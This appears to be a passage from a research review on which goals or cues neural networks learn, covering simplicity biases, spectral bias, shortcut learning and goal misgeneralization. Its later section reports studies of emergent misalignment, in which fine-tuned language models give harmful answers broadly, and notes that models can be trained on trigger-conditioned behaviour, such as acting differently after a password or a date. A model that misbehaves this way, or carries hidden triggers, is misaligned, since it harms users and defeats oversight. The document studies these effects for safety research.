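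Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated the prior for a larger network. It had seven yes/no inputs, one yes/no output and two layers of 40 ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Seven yes/no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38, and the network could express almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

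If all functions had been equally probable, even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a formula in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the tenth most common about 0.1%. Extended to all the functions, the formula gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude.

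Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string in a fixed order and applying the Lempel-Ziv measure. This measure, taken from data compression, gives a low value to a string that mostly repeats earlier patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Probability was also correlated with the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, and with two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. The measures did not agree perfectly, since some capture regularities that others do not.

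This result is evidence of more than trivial simplicity because the measure of complexity does not refer to the network, so the result could have come out the other way. Carlsmith has doubts about the theory behind this work but finds the experiments more substantive for the same reason.

### The Levin-type bound and an objection

The theory is an upper limit on probability. For a function *f* that comes from a random setting of the parameters, it states that

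P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b).

K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on *f*. Since K(f) appears in the exponent, each additional unit of complexity divides the limit by a fixed factor.

The idea behind the bound is a way of writing short descriptions. Suppose we have a program that describes the network and how its parameters are drawn. From this we can work out the probability of every function and assign code words, with the shortest going to the most probable functions. A function of probability P(f) then needs a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The program and the code word together identify *f*, so

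K(f) ≤ (length of the program) + log₂(1/P(f)) + a constant.

Rearranging this gives a bound of the stated form, with *a* equal to 1. A very probable function must have a short description.

Carlsmith worries that this is close to vacuous. The argument works for any distribution over parameters, because the distribution itself supplies the code. On this reading, a probable function is simple only in the sense that it is easy to encode for someone who already has the distribution. Carlsmith mentions Mingard's 2021 claim that the result is not trivial, but says he does not yet understand how.

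The length of the program that describes a network may provide an answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues require the map from parameters to functions to be simple, meaning that its description is much shorter than the descriptions of the functions. Suppose someone wires a network so that half of all parameter settings produce one very complicated proxy goal. The bound still holds, but it allows this high probability because any program that describes the network must also describe the proxy goal, which makes the program long. If a short program describes the network, the bound rules out such cases. The bound is therefore informative about networks that are simple by some independent standard, although that standard again depends on a choice of programming language.

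Still, the bound is of little use for comparing two particular goals. It would hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally probable, each with probability 2^(−128), so it does not predict a bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their theoretical arguments do not prove that maps are biased but describe the form that any bias will take. The bound also allows a simple function to be improbable. And if both goals have descriptions shorter than the network's own, the condition fails and the bound may not be informative about either. The evidence that networks favour simple functions therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

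### Changing the starting weights

Networks with ReLU units have much the same bias towards simple functions however widely their starting weights are spread, which makes it hard to test whether the bias explains their success. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) instead used tanh units, which squeeze a weighted sum into the range from −1 to 1. In these networks, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias, so the researchers could change it while keeping the wiring and the data the same.

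Researchers trained networks with ten layers of 40 units on half of the 128 combinations of seven binary inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other half. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and choosing among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the correct function was simple, networks whose starting weights had a narrow spread (a standard deviation of 1) predicted the test half much better than networks whose starting weights had a wide spread (8). The networks with the narrow spread typically learned a function simpler than the correct one, while those with the wide spread typically learned a more complex one.

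In a related test with 100 training inputs, Mingard and colleagues found no solutions with complexity above about 70 in 10,000 samples from the network with narrowly spread starting weights, and none below about 70 from the network with widely spread ones. So the starting weights alone can determine whether a network ends up with a simple or a complex function.

Despite the wide spread, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. If the probabilities fall more slowly, there are enough complex functions that the network will usually compute one, even though each simple function is more probable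 than each complex one.

These arguments use random parameters, whereas training adjusts parameters step by step. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work that found that, to a first approximation, the two methods lead to the same functions with the same probabilities. They add that step-by-step training may have further biases.

The parcel robot shows how such a bias can arise. Training on the yellow bay and the grey canteen always moves the weights (w₁, w₂) along the direction of the input for the yellow bay. If the signals are equally strong, this direction is (1, 1), and a step along it changes the score for a grey bay by 1 − 1 = 0, so the random starting weights still determine the goal. If the colour signal is three times as strong, the direction is (1, 3), and the score changes by 1 − 9 = −8. Small starting weights would then almost always lead to the proxy goal, although only 80%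 of randomly drawn weights that fit the training produce it.

### Learners indifferent to rotation

The robot's two inputs were room type and floor colour, but its designers could have encoded the same information differently, for example as the sum and the difference of the two signals, each divided by √2. This rotates the axes of the input space and, like Goodman's relabelling, loses no information. The inputs a designer chooses form the network's feature basis.

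Rotating the basis makes no difference to some learners. Suppose a learner predicts by taking the dot product of a weight vector *w* and an input *x*, and trains *w* by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If we rotate all the inputs and the starting weights in the same way, *w* stays rotated in that way throughout training. The predictions don't change, because rotating two vectors together preserves their dot product. If the starting weights come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, we can rotate the inputs alone and each set of predictions is still as likely as before, because the rotated starting weights were as likely as the original ones.

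*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that the same holds for fully connected networks of any depth, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Such a learner has no preferred basis among those that a rotation can produce, but it may still be biased towards green over grue, because whether a stone is grue depends on the product of colour and time, and no rotation of the inputs turns a sum into a product. Tripling the colour signal is not a rotation either, so the learner can still be biased towards yellow floors.

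Li and colleagues use a simple task to show how this indifference can increase the number of examples a learner needs. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all zero except for one that is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sign of that number. Suppose the learner has seen fewer than *d*/2 examples. With probability at least one half, the next input has its nonzero number in a place where no example did. This input and the same input with the opposite sign are both at right angles to every example. A learner indifferent to rotations must therefore treat the two alike, although they need different answers. It gets half of such inputs wrong on average, so its overall error is at least 25%. With a thousand places, 499 examples are too few to avoid this error. A network that applied one shared weight to every place could learn the task from a single example.

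Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, share weights in this way by applying the same small filter at every position. Li and colleagues compare them with fully connected networks on the task of deciding which half of a list of random numbers has the larger sum of squares. A two-layer convolutional network needs only a fixed number of examples, however long the list is. For any learner that treats all rotations of its input alike, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the square of the list's length. If such a learner can solve this task, it can also solve every rotated version of it, and it needs many examples to tell these versions apart.

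A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, so both kinds of network can express the solution. The difference comes from the combination of wiring and training rule, which Li and colleagues identify as the key issue. It does not come from expressive power, which Aaronson identified as a way languages can differ beyond vocabulary.

Changing the training rule can also change which redescriptions matter. Li and colleagues list several cases for fully connected networks, each with conditions on the starting weights:

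| Training rule | Changes to the inputs that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Any rotation or reflection |
| Adam and AdaGrad, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter | Reordering the inputs or reversing their signs |
| Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error | Any invertible linear change, including a change of units |

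A learner that ignores the order of its inputs has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels. In one task that Li and colleagues study, the learner must decide whether two white pixels on a black line are side by side or have one pixel between them. On a line of 10,000 pixels, a learner that ignores order needs at least 1,000 examples to reduce its expected error to 25%. If training finds a convolutional network that fits just nine examples, there is a 99% probability that the network makes no errors at all.

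*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) inspired this proof. It compares two common penalties on a learner's weights. L1 adds up the sizes of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. Suppose a rule uses a single feature with a weight of 1, so both penalties equal 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same rule needs two weights of about 0.71. The L2 penalty is still 1, but the L1 penalty rises to about 1.41. As a measure of complexity, L1 therefore depends on the feature basis.

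Ng shows that when only a few of the given features matter, the number of examples a learner with the L1 penalty needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. According to Li and colleagues, Ng also described tasks on which rotation-invariant learners need a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of features. L1 would lose this advantage if the correct rule mixed all the given features evenly. Its preference for rules with few features helps only to the extent that someone chose the right features.

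### Frequency and the form of the input

Researchers can also rank functions by how quickly a network learns them. Any reasonably regular curve is a sum of slow and fast waves. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units on a sum of ten waves, with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50 cycles over the input range. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as high as the slowest. This tendency is called spectral bias.

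Rahaman and colleagues also slightly changed the trained network's parameters in random directions, which disrupted the fast waves much more than the slow ones. They conclude that the settings that produce fast waves occupy only a small part of parameter space. This suggests that functions that are slow to learn may also be improbable under random parameters.

*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports that the bias also appears in networks that classify ordinary images. Changes that made these networks more accurate tended to raise the frequency of the learned function overall but lower it near the examples of each class. So even when frequency is the agreed measure of complexity, a function can become simpler in one region and more complex overall.

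A target's frequency depends on how the inputs are laid out. Rahaman and colleagues placed a thousand points around a circle, gave each a target value from a sum of waves along the circle, and trained a network to predict that value from the point's two coordinates. They then bent the circle into a flower shape with up to 20 petals and kept each point's target value. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the network learned the high-frequency waves. A target that varies rapidly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane, and the network receives only the coordinates in the plane.

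The same experiments show that one set-up can produce different functions. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks on one such flower, changing only the random starting weights. Both classified the points on the curve almost perfectly, but they gave very different answers elsewhere in the plane. A set-up may still determine which functions are more probable than others, even when the outcome of any one training run is a matter of chance.

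The theory of spectral bias uses a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, it measures how far a small adjustment of the parameters that changes the output for one also changes the output for the other. From the kernel one can calculate a set of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. For very wide networks that learn in very small steps, training reduces the error in each pattern separately:

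error in pattern *i* after *t* steps ≈ (starting error) × e^(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the step size and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If one pattern's eigenvalue is a hundred times as large as another's, the network learns that pattern a hundred times as fast. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, prove that the eigenvalues set the speeds in this way. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they show that the smoother patterns are easier to learn.

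The kernel's eigenvalues rank patterns by complexity without needing a programming language. According to *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022), one can interpret spectral bias broadly as a bias towards the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, whether or not they are waves. But the kernel depends on the architecture, and its patterns depend on how the inputs are distributed, so a different network or data set can give a different ranking.

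Engineers can also change the ranking on purpose. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the colour of a pixel from its position. Each network learned from a quarter of the pixels of one image and had to fill in the rest. Networks that received the position as two plain coordinates produced blurred images. The researchers then replaced the coordinates with Fourier features, the values of many waves of different frequencies at that position, which contain the same information in another form.

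They scored the results in decibels, where a higher number means a smaller error:

| Input to the network | Natural images | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One slow wave in each direction | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Waves of many random frequencies | 25.57 | 30.47 |

With the random frequencies, the error was about 4 times smaller for natural images and about 16 times smaller for text, which has many sharp edges. The network had four layers of 256 units in every case, so whether sharp edges were effectively too complex for it to learn depended on the form of the input.

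The amount of change depends on how widely the engineers spread the frequencies. Tancik and colleagues found that with too narrow a spread, the network could not fit the detail, and with too wide a spread, it fit the training points but did badly between them. When they let training adjust the frequencies along with the network's other parameters, the frequencies hardly changed. So training does not necessarily correct an initial choice of how to represent the input.

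### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures a solution's complexity by how much of the parameter space performs nearly as well. The volume of the region where expected error is within a small amount ε of the best possible shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, and the exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. If the error is w² for a single parameter w, the region's width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the region is wider and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, and with *n* examples a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lower λ by a factor of about *n* raised to the difference between the coefficients. With a thousand examples and a difference of 2, the factor is about a million. Replacing w with a new parameter leaves λ unchanged if the conversion is smooth in both directions,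 because such a conversion stretches small volumes only by a limited factor. Unlike a count of nonzero parameters, the coefficient therefore does not depend on how we label the weights. But it is defined only for a given family of models and distribution of data, and a different architecture can give the same function a different coefficient.

### Facts about a set-up

One can construct an architecture that reverses any ranking, much as one can construct a programming language that does. For example, one network could output yes when its score is positive. A second could be identical except for a fixed last step that reverses the sign of the score for the grey loading bay and the yellow canteen, the deliveries on which the robot's two goals disagree. Neither delivery occurs in training, so the two networks compute the same score from the same parameters on every training example, and training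 makes the same adjustments to both. They end up with identical parameters, but whenever the first has learned the intended goal, the second has learned the proxy goal.

Switching a robot's wiring from one of these two networks to the other changes where it takes the parcels, whereas switching the universal computer used to measure description length changes only the complexity numbers we assign to goals. Suppose a speaker of the green language and a speaker of the grue language both draw a million random settings for the same network. They will use different names for some of the functions but will agree on how often each one appears. If one of them predicts that this network favours the intended goal, the prediction may turn out to be wrong, so for a given set-up, a ranking of this kind is a matter of fact and not a convention.

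"Simpler for neural networks" is not a definite claim until everything about the set-up that can change the ranking is specified. This includes at least the wiring, the type of unit, the spread of the starting weights, the form of the inputs, the training rule and the training data. Some differences between set-ups matter little. For example, ReLU networks kept much the same bias whatever the spread of their starting weights. But changing the form of the input was enough to make sharp detail learnable.

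These results are also hard to extend to claims about AI systems. Researchers measured the prior over functions most directly for networks with seven yes/no inputs, and even ten billion random settings will rarely produce a function whose probability is far below one in ten billion. Nobody could sample the goals of a large system this way. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from inductive biases other than simplicity. A more practical way to find out which of two goals a particular network will learn is to train it on data that fit both and see which one it follows.

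## Experiments on which of two goals or cues a network learns

A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the right answer. To find out which of two cues a network learns, researchers can train it on data where both cues predict the right answer and test it on data where they disagree, as the CoinRun experiments did with goals. If researchers explain the result by saying that the network learned the simpler cue, they need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on that result, or the explanation is circular.

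### A conjecture about gridworlds

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, discusses whether reinforcement learning has an implicit Occam's razor that selects among goals that fit the training. It reports no new experiments. It reviews CoinRun and two gridworlds (games on a small grid of squares) built by other researchers, and tentatively suggests that agents usually learn the simpler goal.

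One gridworld is the game in which an agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The post lists three goals that might do about equally well in the short training episodes:

- collect shields and apples;
- collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples;
- collect exactly five shields, then collect apples.

On long episodes the agent behaved as if it had the first goal, which the post treats as the simplest. But this ranking depends on the language used to state the goals. In a language where "useful" describes apples at any time and shields only while a monster is alive, the second goal is "collect useful things", and the first is "collect useful things, and also shields that are not useful". As *Goal Misgeneralization* points out, the agent sometimes received reward for apples and never for picking up a shield, so training did contain the information needed to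 tell the goals apart.

The post suggests that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters and therefore occupies a larger part of the parameter space, which gives a better measure of simplicity than counting words. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to run into the surface. Researchers could estimate how many parameters a goal fixes without knowing which goal the network had learned. The post proposes doing this by perturbing and retraining a few hundred networks, but leaves the experiment untried for lack of time.

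Their CoinRun comparison is weaker. They expect "go to the end of the level" to need fewer neurons than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", but an instruction is usually simpler than the same instruction with another one added. The designers' goal was to get the coin, and the post does not compare that goal with going to the end.

In the other gridworld, the agent learned a crude policy first and then replaced it with a more complicated one. The agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy leaves seven or eight alone. Early in training the agent chopped trees however many remained. Later it chopped only when there were more than six, and the researchers saw this pattern across 256 runs. The two policies were not tied, since the later one earned more reward.

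### Cues that are easy to read before training

Before training a network, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations*, measured how easily it could pick up each cue. They generated images of objects with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some training sets, two of these properties predicted the answer perfectly, so that every triangle might be red, for instance, and every trapezoid orange. After training, they checked how well a linear classifier could recover each property from the network's internal activity.

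The experiments used two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In both, colour was much easier to recover than shape when the two were paired, and shape was easier to recover than texture. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was harder to recover than before training, although shape predicted the answer perfectly.

The order was the same in untrained networks with random parameters, where the linear classifier recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. This was measured before training and could have disagreed with the outcome, so the explanation is not circular. The evidence is still thin, because it consists of one ordering of three properties in two networks. The method also shows which cues a network represents, which is not quite the same as which cue determines its answers.

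A second experiment tested that directly. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half contained an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half contained a hard cue that required an XOR, an operation that is true when two yes/no values differ. Grue is also an XOR for a network that receives a stone's colour and date of examination as separate inputs.

Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 examples. The hard cue matched the correct answer 90% of the time, and they varied the reliability of the easy cue from 50% to 100%. They then tested the network's use of each cue on data in which the other cue was uninformative. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time, so its bias toward the easy cue was not limited to cases where the two cues were equally reliable.

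The researchers defined a cue's difficulty in advance as the size of the smallest network that can extract it, so this comparison is not circular either. But a cue's difficulty then depends on the network's input, just as grue is the easy property for a network connected to Tamara's sensor.

### Separating reliability from availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties of a cue that can be set separately in experiments. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it.

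Each example in their data had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The predictivity of each was the probability that its sign matched the correct answer. The researchers wrote both numbers into a list of 100 inputs. They could amplify one so that it had a larger effect on the list, which made it more available but not more predictive. Because they chose the amplification themselves, they did not have to infer availability from what the network learned.

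When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often than the core feature. Some reliance on both features is sensible, so Hermann and colleagues counted as bias only the reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the statistically best classifier. In a test where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias grew as they added layers.

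Linear networks had little bias, while networks with ReLU or tanh units had more. For a very wide two-layer ReLU network, an approximate theory predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to. It is the one with the larger product

a × μ,

where *a* is the amplification and μ is the distance between the feature's average value and zero, which determines its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. According to the formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore has the greater influence once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The formula gives the direction of the bias and not its strength.

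The parcel robot's result seems to contradict the one for linear networks because the training data differed. The robot had only two weights and no ReLU units, yet tripling the colour signal pushed it towards the yellow-floor goal. In the experiment, the two features sometimes disagreed during training, so a linear network could learn from its errors how much weight to give each. The robot's cues never disagreed in training, so nothing corrected the effect of the stronger signal. Most arguments about proxy goals concern cues that, like the robot's, always agree in training.

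With photographs, the reasoning was closer to circular. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds and found that the background influenced the answers more than its reliability justified. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird, but their only evidence at that point was this reliance. They then made the background smaller and removed its colour, and the networks got better at classifying birds against misleading backgrounds. This is independent evidence, because they made the change first and the accuracy could have stayed the same.

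*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the correct answer, so availability and correlation are hard to separate in data that was not designed for the purpose. When the bird photographs contained two shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect the one that the network learned later. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) extends the earlier image tasks to relations between objects and identifies learning order and position as sources of bias alongside complexity.

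### Colour, shape and colour channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, and it then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. One possible explanation is that colour is a simpler cue than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested this by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze.

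The researchers noticed that the original game shrank each image before passing it to the network, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. The comparison between the two objects had therefore been unfair. The researchers redrew both objects in pure colours, used small mazes, and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training mazes. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of tests counts as a full preference.

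Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many of them chose the line when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made it green. Described in English, both tests set colour against shape, so "colour is simpler than shape" predicts the same result in each.

The network received each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a high value in both the red and the green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line using either grid alone. An agent that uses only the green grid can see a green line against a black background but not a red one, so it will choose a yellow gem over a red line. When the researchers tested the agents on a red line against a green line, with black backgrounds, preferences split roughly evenly, and many agents had no strong preference. The agents' preferences between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences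 between the gem and the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. "Colour" and "shape" were the experimenters' categories and did not match how the network's inputs were divided, so ranking the two goals as described in English meant ranking the wrong candidates.

Only one of 512 agents trained to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A study that trains ten agents would probably miss such a case. A claim about the goal that a set-up produces describes only the most common result.

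Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference in a different maze game, where shape tended to influence agents' choices more than colour. The agents learned to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and some then learned to find a second object. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest.

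Training history also mattered. Features that the game rewarded only in the first stage still attracted agents after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the agents' final preferences considerably. Two agents with the same architecture and the same set of training tasks can therefore end up with different goals.

Brown and Young call the influential features salient. Salience here summarizes what the agents chose, so it would be circular to say that they chose crosses because crosses were salient. The study partly avoids this problem with a small mathematical model of how preferences change during training. The model also predicted the choices of agents with types of training history not used to fit it, and those predictions could have been wrong. But they concern salience within one game and do not rely on any separate measure of simplicity.

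### Narrow and general misbehaviour in language models

A language model is a network that learns to produce text from a very large collection of it. Developers often fine-tune such a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recount that Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that models fine-tuned on insecure computer code began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

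Such examples fit both a narrow policy of misbehaving only on requests like those in the training data and a general policy of misbehaving everywhere. The narrow policy resembles the croin, since it is one thing in training-type cases and another elsewhere, yet most people expected models to learn it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mention a survey taken before the original result was published, in which experts found the broad effect highly unexpected. Human judgement about which generalisation is natural was a poor guide here.

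In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo compared a narrow policy of giving bad advice only on medicine with a policy of general misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce the narrow policy. When one sixth of the examples were bad, the model became generally misaligned, and with a smaller share it learned neither policy well.

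They obtained the narrow policy only by adding a penalty to the training. The penalty grew whenever the model's answers on non-medical subjects moved away from those it gave before fine-tuning. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. Turner and Soligo could now measure two properties of each solution:

- **Efficiency** is how well the solution fits the training examples for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each learned change up and down and recorded the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
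- **Stability** is how well the solution withstands disturbance. They added random noise to each learned change, and the loss of the narrow solution rose faster.

They found the same pattern with three ways of modifying the model, from a single added list of numbers to a larger set of adjustable weights. When they continued training a model with the narrow policy but without the penalty, it returned to the general policy.

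These results are not equally strong evidence about simplicity. The return to the general policy only confirms which solution training reaches, as the original outcome did. The size of the change and the resistance to noise are separate measurements that could have favoured the narrow solution. But Turner and Soligo took them after they knew which solution training had found, and for only one pair of policies in each set-up.

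A more basic difficulty is that the general solution fit the medical examples better, even when each solution had its best scale. Training reduces loss, so the better fit could explain the result without any preference for simplicity. The case therefore differs from that of green and grue, which fit the observed emeralds equally well.

It is odd that a policy of misbehaving everywhere should be better at producing bad medical advice than a policy of misbehaving only on medical questions. One explanation, from the discussion under Turner and Soligo's post, is that the narrow policy must check internally whether a question is medical, and the check sometimes fails. The loss for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word in the training example. Suppose the general model always gives the word a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22, while the narrow model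 gives it 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.001 in the 5% where its check fails. The narrow model's average probability is higher, about 0.86, but its average loss is 0.45, twice the general model's.

Another participant objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so it was unclear why the check would fail. Nobody in the discussion had tested the explanation. If it is right, the condition is a disadvantage because a network carries it out imperfectly, not because it takes longer to describe.

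A third participant reported that conditional policies, such as giving good answers only after a password, take more data and training time to learn than a change in overall manner. Engineers can still train a network to change its behaviour after a stated date, so a network can learn a grue-like policy when the training data reward it.

### Measurements taken before fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 avoided circular reasoning by trying to predict the spread of misbehaviour from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Li, Dai and colleagues measured the distance between the model's internal activity on each of 822 test questions and its average activity on the fine-tuning examples. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across twelve combinations of model and data, questions closer to the examples tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank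 correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The correlation was −0.07 for the models without fine-tuning.

The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Another language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.60). Distance also failed to predict the effect of paraphrasing a question or adding random symbols to its end.

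If harm fades gradually with distance from the training examples, the model has learned neither of the two rival policies, "misbehave on medical questions" and "misbehave everywhere". Li, Dai and colleagues also changed the format of the examples while keeping the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Describing the policies by subject matter leaves out this effect of format.

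The general policy may not be a single policy either. Researchers had found that removing one direction in a model's internal activity reduced misalignment, and this direction looked much the same whichever data had caused the problem. Li, Dai and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were very similar, but the direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the direction for insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

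Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with several schedules for the size of the training steps. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on general questions at an equal or lower loss. This fits the claim that the general solution is easy to reach, but it covers only one model and one data set. In a separate test, the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

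Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on answers. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. The upvoted answers are unlikely to have taught the models a goal of misbehaving. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may also erase some of a model's earlier safety training. If so, part of the misalignment that seems to come from learning a general goal comes from losing an older one, and comparing the simplicity of the two goals would not explain that part.

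### Rankings from different set-ups

The image and maze experiments all concern familiar properties, so their results can be compared. The second row comes from earlier work that Hermann and Lampinen cite, on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Set-up | Cue with more influence |
|---|---|
| Image networks, computer-drawn objects (Hermann and Lampinen) | Colour over shape, and shape over texture |
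| Image networks, ImageNet photographs | Texture over shape |
| Maze agents, red line or yellow gem (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | Colour, for most agents |
| Maze agents, green line or yellow gem (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | Shape, for many agents |
| Maze agents, pairs of 24 objects (Brown and Young) | Shape over colour |

No single ranking of colour, shape and texture fits all five rows of the table. The set-ups differ in their images, networks and training tasks, so the table does not show which difference is responsible. But it does refute the claim that colour is simpler than shape for neural networks in general, if "simpler" means "more likely to be learned".

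A rule for predicting which cue a network learns could hold more widely than any ranking of cues. Hermann and Lampinen's result suggests that a network will favour whichever cue is easiest to read from its activity before training. That rule might hold in every set-up in the table even if a different cue wins in each, because which cues are easy to read depends on the random network's inputs and wiring. To test it, researchers would have to measure how easily each cue can be read from many untrained networks, write down their predictions, and then train the networks. The published studies do this for a few cues and networks.

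Even a rule that passed such a test might have done so because of features the set-ups share. Nearly all image networks receive pictures as red, green and blue values, and many use similar units and training methods. Agreement among them would be good evidence about another network of the same sort, but weaker evidence about one that receives a different kind of input. Similarly, agreement among programming languages may reflect the shared needs of programmers.

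The experiments also compare only the cues that researchers thought to name. In the maze game, the researchers compared colour with shape, but many agents had learned to look at one colour channel. Even when a test separates two goals, the network may have learned a third that agrees with one of them on the test. For the goals that people worry about in advanced systems, nobody has yet built both a dataset that fits two of them equally well and a measure of which one is simpler for that network that can be applied beforehand.

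## The complexity of a goal given what the model already represents

The measures discussed so far count everything needed to describe a goal from scratch. For the goal of getting coins, that includes which patterns of pixels make up a coin. A system that has learned a lot about its surroundings may not need most of this description. If a game-playing network already distinguishes coins from walls in order to predict what happens next, giving it the goal of getting coins only requires connecting that concept to its choice of actions. The complexity that matters would be what the goal adds to what the network already represents, which may be so little that differences in complexity between goals hardly matter.

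### Conditional complexity and pointers

Kolmogorov complexity has a conditional form. The complexity of a string *s* given another string *w* is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when the computer can read *w* for free:

K_U(s | w) = min { |p| : U(p, w) = s }

Let *w* be a complete record of a network's world model, which is everything it represents about how its surroundings work. If *w* already describes coins, the program for "get the coin" does not need its own description of them. It only needs a pointer, which is AI safety researchers' term for an instruction to look up the item at a certain location in *w*.

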